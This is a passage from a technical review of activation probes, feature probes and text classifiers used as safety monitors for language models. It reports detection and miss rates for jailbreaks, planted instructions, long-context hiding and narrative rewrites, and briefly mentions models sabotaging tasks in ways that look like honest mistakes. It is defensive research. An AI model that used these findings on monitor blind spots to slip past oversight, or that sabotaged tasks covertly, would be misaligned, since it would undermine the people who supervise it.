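More varied training data may help more than changing the probe's input. In another task, Ivanova and colleagues trained feature probes to predict whether a model was about to stop reasoning about a mathematical puzzle. The probes did better when trained on non-mathematical tasks, such as ethical dilemmas, chemistry and reading comprehension, than when trained on puzzles like those in the test. Raw probes benefited similarly in a task that involved predicting when a frustrated model would issue a command to delete itself. The researchers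 credit the variety of the broader training sets. The test sets contained only 58 and 100 examples, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but a difference in test difficulty can't explain it because the narrowly and broadly trained probes were tested on the same examples.

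## How do classifiers that read only text fare under the same shifts?

Text classifiers also lose accuracy under distribution shift, and neither they nor probes perform better on every kind of new input. When researchers trained both on the same data, some text classifiers matched or beat the probes. The main reasons to monitor activations are that probes add almost no computation to a model that is already running, and that they tend to miss different attacks than text classifiers do.

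Text classifiers are hard to compare with probes because they are also neural networks that compute activations. A fine-tuned classifier usually ends in a linear layer much like a raw probe, but fine-tuning adjusts the whole network, while training a probe leaves it unchanged. In published comparisons, the classifier and the probe often also differ in network size and training data.

### Published guard models against a raw probe

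Fomin compared the leave-one-dataset-out raw probe on Llama-3.1-8B with Meta's PromptGuard 2, LlamaGuard, and the same Llama model prompted as a judge. The table gives the percentage of attacks each caught. The probe appears twice because a fair comparison needs similar false-positive rates.

| | PromptGuard 2 | Raw probe, strict threshold | LlamaGuard | Llama judge | Raw probe, looser threshold |
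|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts flagged | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7 | 45.8 | 97.4 | 85.8 | 64.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 20.4 | 28.9 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| Instructions planted in emails, code and tables | 37.3 | 20.5 | 27.4 | 7.1 | 53.1 |
| Instructions planted in tool output | – | 24.3 | – | 21.5 | 91.5 |
| Password extraction | 100.0 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 31.8 | 68.7 |

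LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests, compared with 64.7% for the probe, but the probe caught about twice as many jailbreaks and planted instructions. When the probe was set to PromptGuard 2's much lower false-positive rate, it outperformed PromptGuard 2 only on harmful requests.

A feature probe would not have closed the gap to LlamaGuard on harmful requests. At its default threshold, the feature probe caught about 68% of harmful requests and flagged 6.7% of harmless prompts, almost the same as the raw probe (calculated from Fomin's results for each dataset).

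Much of the pattern in the table may come from how the classifiers were trained rather than from whether they read text or activations. Fomin did not retrain the guard models on the benchmark, but trained the probe on 16 of the benchmark's 17 datasets, including attacks similar to the ones left out. LlamaGuard is designed to recognise harmful content, and an instruction hidden in an email may contain none. Some of these public datasets may also have been in the guard models' training data, which would give those models an unfair advantage.

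PromptGuard 2's perfect score on password extraction also calls for caution. The password prompts all share a system prompt that includes an instruction never to reveal the password, so a classifier that flags that wording would score 100% whatever the user wrote.

Two other published detectors, both fine-tuned versions of the small text encoder DeBERTa, failed in opposite ways. ProtectAI's detector flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught only 8% of planted instructions and no plain harmful requests. Deepset's caught nearly every attack but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts, which makes it useless as a monitor.

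The judge's results depended heavily on its instructions. Fomin tried four wordings on about 10,000 prompts, some harmless and some with planted instructions:

| Judge's instructions | Planted instructions caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request for a verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentions planted instructions | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
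| Casts the model as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

With the security analyst wording, the judge flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset, so it seems to have treated almost any email as an attack. The raw probe caught 68.2% of attacks at about the same false-positive rate as the judge given worked examples. A fifth wording asked the judge to reason first, but it ran out of space before reaching a verdict.

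### Text classifiers trained on the same data

Goodfire's test at Rakuten is fairer to text classifiers because the fine-tuned DeBERTa and the feature probe learned from the same synthetic messages. DeBERTa tied with the probe on exact matches and beat it on partial ones, though it was considerably smaller than the Llama model that supplied the probe's activations. In this test, a developer could have had the same robustness to real traffic without an SAE. Goodfire argues mainly that the probe is easier to maintain, because a team that already runs a sidecar model can add a probe for each new rule without retraining anything else.

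Prompting Llama 3.1 8B to act as a judge did much worse than either, with an F1 of 51%, compared with 96% for the feature probe on the same model. The model's activations evidently contained information that was missing from its written answers. But part of the gap reflects training, because the probe had labelled examples and the judge had only instructions. Larger judges did about as well as the probe, but GPT-5 Mini cost roughly 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 roughly 500 times as much.

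In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues ran a broader test with probes on raw activations. Their monitors were designed to detect conversations in which an AI's output, such as medical advice, could have serious consequences. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with synthetic conversations, fine-tuned several text classifiers on the same data, and prompted other models to act as judges. The six test datasets included medical notes, mental health conversations and tool use.

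The best probes had a higher AUROC than a fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and a prompted Llama-3.1-8B, but a lower one than a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the largest prompted models. The gap was clearer at a 1% false-positive rate, where the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model detected 55%. GPT-4o supplied the test labels, which may favour language models that classify conversations similarly.

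Adding just 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting improved the probes significantly, and with more examples they overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. Which method does better therefore depends on whether the developer has labelled deployment data, which the prompted model doesn't need.

### Cyber misuse on Gemini

Google DeepMind's tests of probes for its Gemini models show that probes and text-only classifiers can respond differently to distribution shifts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained raw probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to recognise because an attacker and a defender may ask almost the same question.

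The probes trained on short prompts and on conversations with several turns. They never saw three of the kinds of attack used in testing:

- Long-context attacks, which place a harmful request before, after or between copies of software repositories. Similarly built harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.
- Published jailbreaks, applied automatically to harmful requests.
- Narrative rewrites, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each harmful request into part of a story.

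The test also included harmless coding prompts from a different Google product and harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge with the probe the researchers selected for further study and with a simple linear probe that averages over all tokens.

| | Flash as judge | Selected probe | Averaging linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed (%)** | | | |
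| Short, undisguised | 8.6 | 8.6 | 13.7 |
| Several turns | 13.5 | 26.3 | 63.3 |
| Long context | 6.1 | 3.0 | 99.1 |
| Published jailbreaks | 8.7 | 2.4 | 70.5 |
| Narrative rewrites | 20.7 | 42.5 | 47.6 |
| **Harmless prompts flagged (%)** | | | |
| Short coding prompts | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Cybersecurity questions | 14.1 | 6.7 | 11.4 |
| Long context | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The averaging probe failed on long prompts because a few harmful tokens barely change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. For example, if 100 tokens score 10 and 900,000 score −1, the average is about −0.999. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average within each ten-token window and keeps the highest result. This finds the harmful passage, but each extra window adds another chance of a false alarm. One probe that took the maximum over single tokens flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

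One of the text monitors, the smaller and cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, also did poorly on long prompts, missing 55.4% of the long-context attacks.

Kramár and colleagues based their overall score on a weighted error rate that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Flash scored 2.04%, Pro 2.21%, the selected probe 2.64% and Flash Lite 3.71%. Flash and Pro beat every probe in these results, although Kramár and colleagues write that one probe outperformed every language model. The best probe scored 2.38% and was trained partly on long prompts, at 22 times the usual training cost.

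Kramár and colleagues then combined the probe and the language model in a cascade, where the probe decides the clear cases and the language model decides the rest. One cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The researchers conclude that distribution shift remains difficult for both probes and language models, and that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor. Their findings nevertheless informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini.

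### How quickly do text classifiers go out of date?

New attacks appear month after month while a monitor is in use. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured the effect of this with 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones dated from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the first month's prompts and then left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

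Retraining every week largely solved the problem, even when the classifier labelled the new prompts itself. At a 0.1% false positive rate, this raised detection over the whole period from 95.8% to 99.7%, the same as retraining on correct labels. Self-labelling works only while attacks change slowly enough for last week's classifier to label this week's prompts correctly. When the classifier started with one week of labelled data instead of a month, retraining on its own labels did slightly worse at a 1% false positive rate than not retraining.

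Piet and colleagues also trained a version that left the language model unchanged and learned only a classifier on top, which amounts to a probe on the raw activations of a separate model. With 1% false positives and no retraining, it caught 96.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% for the fully fine-tuned model. The fully fine-tuned model's result varied by about two points between training runs, so the gap is no real evidence that either lasts longer. Weekly retraining with correct labels brought both to almost 100%. When they were retrained on labels they had assigned themselves, the fully fine-tuned model reached 99.8%, but the classifier on the unchanged model fell to 95.6%. Full fine-tuning may therefore help a monitor follow slow change, although Piet and colleagues ran this comparison only once.

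Even the retrained text classifier missed most successful jailbreaks when the attacks changed suddenly. AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attacks absent from the data, search for text that breaks a model's safety training. The classifier caught 10% and 14% of their prompts that drew a harmful response, respectively. Another method caught 51% and 79% by testing what a suspected jailbreak does. It removes the harmful request from the prompt, inserts ten others in turn, and checks whether a language model answers them. This method needs no examples of the attack, but it requires several calls to a language model for each suspicious prompt.

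The data are from 2023, and the researchers reconstructed part of the traffic from votes on a website that shared jailbreaks. More recent evidence from a deployed system supports the same conclusion. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a text classifier, trained on about 200,000 records, that the security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. Between April and June, the company found threats that the classifier had missed and selected six for study. Three used new disguises, namely classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical symbols. The other three involved kinds of harm that the classifier had not covered, such as helping people gamble. Because the researchers chose only threats that got through, the six cases do not show how often the classifier failed. But some of the failures came from a change in what counts as harmful, and a feature probe trained under the old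 definition would not have been trained to flag those cases either.

Scores on public benchmarks can overstate how well guard models handle new prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), every guard model did substantially worse on 145 newly written prompts than on 1,300 public ones. WildGuard-7B fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. The guard models may have seen some of the public prompts in training, but the new prompts may also have been harder.

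Adding examples of each new attack can have side effects. Tehabsim and colleagues changed the reference examples that activation-based detectors use, and found that improving detection of one family of jailbreaks could reduce detection of others. A developer who updates a monitor therefore has to retest it on old attacks.

### Do text and activation monitors miss different attacks?

The value of running two monitors depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose each misses 20% of attacks, and a prompt is blocked if either monitor flags it. If their misses are independent, 4% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, the second monitor catches nothing extra. If each also flags a different 1% of harmless prompts, the false-positive rate doubles to 2%. A fair test therefore has to compare the pair with a single monitor at the same false-positive rate.

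Anthropic ran such a test on its defences against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares a raw probe trained on the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers fine-tuned from smaller models, one of them Claude Haiku 4.5. The test data were about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to break the system, none of whom had contributed training data. Each monitor's threshold was set to give 0.1% false positives on real users' prompts.

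The probe nearly matched the larger text classifier and beat the smaller one, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Using a weighted average of the probe's and the larger text classifier's scores let through substantially fewer attacks than using either alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped much less. The two text classifiers' rankings of the exchanges also correlated more with each other than the probe's ranking did with the larger classifier's. The researchers tuned the weights for each pair on the test data, but equal weights did almost as well, so the tuning probably accounts for little of the gain.

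The deployed system uses the probe to screen every exchange. In a trial on live traffic, it sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a text classifier and then combined the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier score

For example, if the probe gives 2 and the text classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25, so a strongly negative text classifier score can outweigh a probe score that moderately indicates harm. The system refused 0.05% of traffic and used about an eighth as much compute as an earlier cascade built only from text classifiers.

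In about 1,700 hours of attempted attacks on the system with the probe, people found one serious weakness in roughly 198,000 tries. The text-only cascade had five in 569,000, or about 1.7 per 198,000. The difference is too small to show that adding the probe made the system harder to break, but the version with the probe used much less compute and showed no sign of being weaker.

Other results also suggest that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding a small fine-tuned text classifier to the probe improved the result, even though the classifier alone did worse than the probe. In the Gemini tests, Flash and the selected probe missed the same share of undisguised short attacks, but Flash missed more than three times as many published jailbreaks as the probe, and the probe missed twice as many narrative rewrites as Flash. A different threshold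 can't explain this, since it would move both miss rates in the same direction. However, Anthropic's probe used a larger model than its text classifiers did, as did the probes in most of McKenzie and colleagues' comparisons. Some of the difference may therefore come from combining two different models rather than text with activations.

A cascade can also lose the benefit of the second monitor if the first scores an attack as almost certainly harmless. Biswas found that when three published text classifiers missed an attack, they gave it, on average, less than about a 1% chance of being an attack. The worst cases were instructions placed in documents where the instructions themselves contained nothing harmful, such as an order to reply in code. A language model acting as judge missed the same kind of attack. If one of these classifiers screened traffic and escalated only doubtful cases, such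 attacks would never reach the second monitor. Fomin's raw probe looks more suitable as a first stage. Its best overall threshold was 0.01, so many of the attacks it missed at 0.5 still scored above most harmless prompts, and a low threshold would have escalated them.

A monitor can also add information by looking across prompts. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) built one that uses activations to detect when a stream of attacks no longer resembles any known method. It estimates how unusual the last ten prompts would be for each known method. If even the best-fitting method fits badly three times in a row, the monitor raises an alarm and sends every later prompt in the stream for closer review. With this monitor or a version with a longer memory added, PromptGuard 2 caught 7 to 10 percentage points more of the jailbreaks that would have succeeded. The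 gain was in the same range for MTK, a detector that already uses activations, so much of the benefit probably comes from pooling evidence across prompts. The monitor requires an attacker's prompts to arrive together.

The case for monitoring activations is clearest when the text doesn't contain the evidence. For example, a model may sabotage a task with an action that looks like an honest mistake. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes for sabotage and unspoken deception outperformed every text monitor that saw only the model's actions. Such a probe can be only as accurate as the model's beliefs, so it would miss harm that the model doesn't recognise.

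The combined systems from Google and Anthropic use raw probes. A feature probe draws on the same activations, so it should complement a text classifier for much the same reasons. Neither company's results show whether it would work better in that role than a raw probe.

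## Why do some studies find an advantage and others a loss?

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the raw probes used for comparison. Feature probes beat raw probes more often when the feature probe uses every token of a text and the raw probe uses only one, but much of that lead disappears when the raw probe does too. SAEs also lose some of the signal a monitor needs, mainly on shifted data, and the text used to train the SAE affects how well a feature probe can perform. These factors don't fully explain the Rakuten result, where a feature probe transferred better than strong raw probes.

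### How much signal does an SAE lose?

The cleanest test of whether an SAE loses information is to train the same type of probe on a model's activations and on the SAE's reconstructions of them. Smith and colleagues did this with linear probes on Gemma 2 9B. Both inputs have the same number of dimensions, so neither probe has more capacity to overfit.

On new prompts from the training source, reconstruction lowered the probe's AUROC by only 0.0018, which means it misordered about 2 more of every 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. On the shifted prompts, the AUROC fell by 0.048, or about 48 more misordered pairs per 1,000. A developer who tested only on prompts from the training source would hardly have noticed the loss.

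Redundancy could explain the difference. On the training source, many patterns predict the label, including shortcuts, so a probe that loses one can use another. After a shift, fewer of these patterns still predict the label, so losing one matters more. Another possible explanation is that the SAE reconstructs the shifted prompts less accurately. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

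When Smith and colleagues fine-tuned the SAE on chat data, the loss on shifted prompts fell by about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. The same kind of fine-tuning closed about half of the gap between sparse feature probes and the raw probe, and clearly improved the best single feature. Chat data therefore seems to have helped mostly by concentrating the signal in fewer features, and less by preserving signal that the SAE had been losing.

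Reconstructions can also make the loss look worse than it is for a feature probe. Substituting the decoder's formula into the probe's formula gives

w·ĥ + b = (W_decᵀ w)·z + (w·b_dec + b)

so a linear probe on the reconstruction is itself a feature probe, but one whose weights must fit a pattern set by the decoder. A probe on the full list of features can choose any weights. It can match every score the reconstruction allows and may be able to do better. The practical difficulty is finding good weights for tens of thousands of features from a few thousand examples. A probe limited to 20 features avoids that difficulty, but it can't use a signal that the SAE has spread across hundreds.

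### Is the missing signal in the part the SAE leaves out?

Rahman attributes the losses in SAEGuardBench to the way SAEs are trained. Squared error rewards an SAE for reconstructing the directions along which activations vary most, but activations may vary little along the directions that separate safe from unsafe prompts. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along a direction unrelated to safety and a variance of 1 along another that separates the two classes perfectly. An SAE that drops the second direction loses all of the safety signal while still retaining about 99% of the variance.

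Rahman's evidence comes from a small set of directions related to safety. The second most important direction accounted for 13% of the variance in the SAE's reconstruction and 58% of the variance in the remainder (the activation minus its reconstruction). This suggests that the SAE captured that direction poorly, but if the percentages are shares of different totals, they don't show how much was lost. For example, if the reconstruction had nine times the variance of the remainder, the variance along that direction would be about twice as large in the reconstruction as in the remainder.

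Rahman's probe on both the features and the raw activations came close to the raw probe's performance, but this is only weak evidence that the features lost information. The combined probe has all the raw probe's inputs, so it should score about as well whether the features lack the signal or only make it harder to find.

An experiment by Bricken and colleagues is a further reason for caution. They trained a classifier on the remainder alone, and it performed about as well as classifiers trained on the features or on the full activations. Both the remainder and the features evidently contained plenty of signal, so finding signal in one doesn't show that the other lacks it.

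Bricken and colleagues propose shrinkage as the explanation, though they did not test it. A penalty on feature strength makes active features weaker than they should be, which leaves a faint copy of each one in the remainder. Similarly, in the toy SAE with the weapons and cooking features, the first entry of the remainder is exactly 0.5 whenever the weapons feature fires. A classifier can recover such a faint signal by giving it a large weight. SAEs that enforce sparsity without penalizing feature strength may leave less of each feature in the remainder.

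Where features did worse than raw activations, Bricken and colleagues could close the gap by also giving the feature probe the prediction of a classifier trained on the part of the activations that the features don't capture. A developer could do the same, but this added input has no readable label, and readable labels are part of the reason for using features.

Lost information probably explains part of the small deficit in Smith and colleagues' experiment. It less convincingly explains Rahman's losses of more than 0.2 on two Gemma models, which are over four times the loss that reconstruction caused for Smith and colleagues' probe. Either Rahman's SAEs lost far more signal or something else also hurt the feature probes.

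### How can a dictionary be out of distribution?

A feature probe learns from two sets of data. A large body of unlabelled text first determines which features exist, and a much smaller set of labelled examples then sets the probe's weights. Deployment traffic can differ from either.

The unlabelled text matters because the dictionary has room for a limited number of concepts. Suppose that leaving out a concept adds 1 to the squared error on every token where the concept is present. If the concept appears on one in 100,000 tokens of web text, leaving it out raises the average error by 0.00001. If it appears on one in 100 tokens of chat traffic, leaving it out raises the average error by 0.01. Giving the concept its own feature therefore reduces the average error by 1,000 times as much when the dictionary is trained on the chat traffic.

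*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem geometrically. A model's activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and a change in the input text rotates those directions. For example, if activations have two entries and the training data vary only along the first, a dictionary that covers one direction learns that one. If the new data vary along a line 30° away from it, the dictionary misses sin²(30°), or 25%, of their variation.

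For the general case, they define the misalignment as

Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖

where Π_new and Π_dict are the matrices that project an activation onto the main directions of the new data and of the dictionary. They prove that misalignment adds at most

½ (λ_max − λ_min) Δ²

to the projection error. Here λ_max and λ_min are the new activations' largest and smallest average squared lengths along any direction. In the example, Δ² is 0.5. If λ_max is 1 and λ_min is 0, the bound is 0.25, exactly the share that the dictionary misses. (Real dictionaries have enough features to reach nearly every direction to some extent, so the main directions are a simplification.)

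Their remedy rotates the decoder's directions towards those of the new data and then refits the decoder. It needs about 2,000 unlabelled activations and takes a few seconds on small models. On GPT-2 Small, they swapped the SAE's reconstructions into the model while it processed prompts designed to induce hallucinations. This changed the model's prediction error by 0.0406 before the adjustment and by 0.0017 after it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the change in error fell only from 0.0652 to 0.0602.

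However, this method can't make a feature probe more robust. It leaves the encoder unchanged, so every input produces the same feature activations as before, and a probe on those features gives the same score. Lim and colleagues list adapting the encoder as future work. In GPT-2, they repaired most of the damage without changing any feature values, so a bad reconstruction can come from a misaligned decoder while the features still contain most of what the model needs.

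### What does matching the training data change?

Matching the SAE's training data to the task has helped in some experiments, but it has not reliably put feature probes ahead of raw probes. Bricken and colleagues found that the format of the text also matters. Chat models learn from text with tags that mark who is speaking, so the texts used to train the SAE and the probe need those tags too. Adding them to the probe's data improved the feature probe. Consistent tags also helped the raw probe, so part of this effect comes from the language model, not the SAE.

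Adding biology text to the SAE's training data improved results on the synthetic test sets but not on the human-written prompts, which fits the idea that a dictionary has its own training distribution. The added text was also synthetic, so the SAE may have learned features suited to synthetic writing about biology. If so, extra domain text helps most when it resembles real traffic in both style and subject.

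Smith and colleagues provide a counterexample. They fine-tuned the SAE on chat data to match the text the monitor would read, but feature probes still did not outperform the alternatives.

### Can a different training method make features transfer better?

*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* tests a change to how SAEs are trained. Words that often appear together encourage feature absorption, so the researchers disrupted these pairings by randomly replacing 30% of the tokens with an ellipsis before the language model processed the text. They then trained the SAE on the resulting activations.

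The features were tested on the eight shifted tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. With 20 active features per token, masking raised the average AUROC by 1.48% on Pythia-160M and 2.4% on Gemma-2-2B, two small open models. This narrowed the gap with raw probes, which still scored higher on both.

The gains on ordinary test data were less consistent. The paper reports that masking improved probes on a few features at every sparsity level, but its figures show gains at only three of the four levels on Pythia, by up to 2.1 points, and at one of the four on Gemma. The researchers tested transfer only at the sparsest setting, so it is unclear whether masking would improve transfer for SAEs with more active features, which usually make better probes.

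Other improvements to SAEs have done little to improve probing. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs reconstruct activations more accurately at a given sparsity, but probe scores rose only slightly, and the trend was not statistically significant.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues had more success by replacing the SAE with classical dictionary learning and a per-input solver, which they tested on activations from real language models as well as on synthetic data. On Gemma-2-2B, probes on these features beat probes on TopK SAE features on all eight datasets. On Pythia-70M, a very small model, this was the only method of extracting features without labels that beat raw activations. These results support their view that SAEs learn poor dictionaries, but the real-model tests used a standard probing benchmark and didn't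 include the new combinations of concepts from the synthetic tests.

A good score on such a benchmark doesn't prove that a dictionary contains meaningful concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze core parts of an SAE at random values, yet probes on a few of its features remained competitive. A random feature still measures something about the activation, and among tens of thousands of them, some will happen to correlate with almost any label, so a probe can do well because it has many features to choose from. Features chosen this way have no obvious reason to keep working after a shift, although the study did not test transfer.

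### A comparison across 113 datasets

Researchers can also produce an apparent advantage by training many probes and reporting the best test score from each group, because the best score partly reflects luck that a developer can't rely on. Kantamneni and colleagues designed their main comparison to avoid this. It covered 113 classification tasks and used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

For each task, they trained five kinds of classifier on raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They picked the one with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they added feature probes to the candidates and repeated the selection. The change in test score measures what a developer would gain from having feature probes.

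Suppose the best raw probe scores 0.92 on validation data and 0.91 on test data, while a feature probe scores 0.93 and 0.90. Choosing by validation score selects the feature probe, so having the extra option lowers the test score by 0.01. A researcher who instead kept the higher of the two test scores could never report such a loss.

With plenty of balanced training data, this procedure chose a feature probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder by reducing the training set to as few as two examples and, in a separate test, varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The procedure chose feature probes on up to 40 tasks in some of these conditions, but the average score still did not improve.

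In a third test, they flipped up to half of the training labels. Wrong labels would also have made it unreliable to choose between probes on validation data, so they compared one feature probe directly with logistic regression on raw activations. The raw probe did better on average. Goodfire found roughly the opposite on mislabelled personal data, mostly using random forests for both kinds of probe, so the effect of label errors may depend on the classifier or the task.

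Adding more candidates can itself lower the test score, because each one is another chance for a candidate to do well on validation by luck. This doesn't fully account for the finding, since feature probes also did worse on average when the researchers directly compared the best probe of each kind.

In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe how their early positive results disappeared. On some datasets with noisy labels, feature probes seemed to do better when the researchers took the best test scores. Once they had to choose using validation data, they could no longer reliably pick the better method. They write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly faded when they put more work into the alternative.

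A commenter on the post objects that even an ideal SAE might lose this comparison. The researchers used one layer for every task and chose it because raw probes did best there on average. If the model has no clear feature for a concept at that layer, a raw probe can still combine many weakly related signals, but a probe limited to a few features can't. Someone replying to the comment agrees that the choice somewhat favours raw probes but expects the effect to be small. Nobody has repeated the comparison with the layer chosen separately for each task.

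### Does the raw probe see the whole text?

Pooling can change which kind of probe looks better. When a study compares a probe on max-pooled features with a probe on the last token's raw activations, the difference in scores reflects both the features and the number of tokens each probe uses.

Using the same pooling for the feature probe and the raw-activation probe doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Bricken and colleagues max-pooled both features and raw activations, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that max-pooling works poorly on raw activations and suspect that the weak raw probe contributed to Bricken and colleagues' positive result.

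They therefore built a raw probe that learns where to look:

score = Σ_t a_t (v·h_t), with a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_s exp(q·h_s)

Here h_t is the activation at token t. The vector v scores each token, as the weights of an ordinary raw probe do. The vector q determines how much each token counts, through weights a_t that add up to 1. Training fits both vectors together.

Suppose a prompt has three tokens whose scores under v are −1, 4 and −1, and whose values of q·h are 0, 3 and 0. The attention weights are then about 0.05, 0.91 and 0.05, so the final score is about 3.5. Using only the last token's score would give −1, and a plain average would give about 0.7. The attention probe gives the important token most of the weight, with only twice as many parameters as an ordinary raw probe.

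Kantamneni and colleagues ran the pooling comparison on 60 randomly chosen datasets, with 128 features in each feature probe.

| Feature probe | Raw probes it had to beat | Datasets won by features |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Max-pooled or last token, chosen on validation data | Attention-pooled or last token, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

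More than half of the wins from max-pooling disappeared once the raw probe could also use the whole text. This drop depends on only a few datasets, since the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. Ties or exclusions may have reduced the original 60 datasets to 46.

In hate speech detection, for example, whether features show an advantage depends on which raw probe they are compared with. The best pooled feature probe had an AUROC of 0.788, higher than the last-token raw probe's 0.722 but lower than the attention-pooled raw probe's 0.812.

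Pooling matters less when the model has already gathered the information in one place. Smith and colleagues think this is why max-pooling helped them little. They could read the marker that ends the user's turn, where the model seems to gather the information it has computed about the request. A shorter or more scattered clue, such as one phrase in a long document, may never reach that marker in a usable form.

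Converting each pooled feature to 1 or 0 might partly explain Gallifant and colleagues' favourable result, but the same conversion made feature probes perform worse on Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets.

All of these pooling tests used test data from the same source as the training data. They show that comparing against a weak raw probe can create an apparent advantage, but not that attention-pooled raw probes transfer better. Nobody has published a test of an attention-pooled raw probe on Bricken and colleagues' translated and encoded prompts, so it is unclear how much of the 0.96 to 0.90 lead they reported would remain.

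### Why did features beat attention probes at Rakuten?

In Goodfire's tests, attention-pooled probes did better on real messages than the ordinary raw probe but worse than the feature probe, so a weak baseline can't fully explain the feature probe's advantage.

The studies' different tasks may partly explain their different results. Kantamneni and colleagues' probes classify a whole text, so learning which tokens matter is a major advantage. Rakuten's monitor classifies each token separately, and the evidence for a phone number is mostly in the number itself. Goodfire also suspects that attention probes did relatively poorly because this task is unusual.

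Features may also suit personal data because an SAE is more likely to have a single feature that matches it. According to Smith and colleagues, the feature probes in Kantamneni and colleagues' study did better on simple datasets where the SAE had one highly relevant feature, and worse on subtler ones. Names, addresses and phone numbers are concrete categories that appear constantly in web text, so an SAE is likely to have features for them. Harmful intent depends on how several ideas in a request relate to each other, so a single feature is less likely to capture it. This explanation seems the most plausible of those available, but testing it would require comparing both kinds of label with the same SAE and classifiers.

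Goodfire also suggests that its smaller dictionary helped. Its SAE had eight features per activation dimension, whereas most earlier studies used about 32. A larger dictionary can split a general concept into narrow features, and the probe may then learn only some of them from a small training set.

The available evidence mostly goes against this suggestion. The SAEs in the masking experiment had only 4,096 features, fewer than two for each entry in Gemma-2-2B's activation vector, and raw probes still transferred better. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary size made almost no difference between about 16,000 and one million features, though they tested this without a distribution shift. The number of features active at once mattered more, and probes performed better on SAEs with more active features.

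Goodfire's result may also differ from earlier ones because its shift from synthetic to real messages was larger, or because it involved Japanese text. Goodfire did not measure its shift in a way that allows comparison with the earlier studies. Japanese is the more plausible explanation, because Llama 3.1 does not officially support it and Goodfire trained the SAE partly on Japanese text. Raw activations may be harder to use in a language the model handles less well, and the Japanese training text may have given the SAE features that one trained on general English text would lack. This would also fit the exception for English, where the raw probe did better on familiar data.

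### The studies side by side

The table covers the main direct comparisons of feature probes and raw probes under distribution shift. A dash means the published account does not give that detail.

| Study | Task | Shift | Tokens used | Dictionary size | Raw baseline | Result for features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Bioweapons prompts | Languages and encodings | All, by maximum | – | Logistic regression, max-pooled | Ahead, 0.96 to 0.90 AUROC |
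| Goodfire | Personal data | Synthetic to real messages | Each token separately | 32,768 | Boosted trees and attention probes | Ahead in recall |
| Fomin, Gemma-3-27B | Malicious prompts | New datasets | Last | – | Logistic regression | Ahead, 76.2% to 68.3% accuracy |
| Fomin, Llama-3.3-70B | Malicious prompts | New datasets | Last | – | Logistic regression | Slightly behind, 81.2% to 83.0% accuracy |
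| Fomin, Llama-3.1-8B | Malicious prompts | New datasets | Last | 131,072 | Logistic regression | Behind, 0.838 to 0.912 AUROC |
| Smith and colleagues | Harmful intent | New jailbreaks and sources | Maximum or one fixed position | – | Linear probe | Usually slightly behind |
| Rahman | Jailbreaks | Includes new datasets | – | – | Linear probe | Behind on all four models |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Eight varied tasks | Languages, names, harder examples | Last | 131,072 | Logistic regression | Behind overall |
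| Tillman and Mossing | Restricted content | Languages and formats | Features: maximum; raw: last | 512,000 | Linear probe | Behind in two of four tests at equal in-distribution scores |
| Heindrich and colleagues | Answerability | New question types | – | About 131,000 | Linear probe | Mixed |

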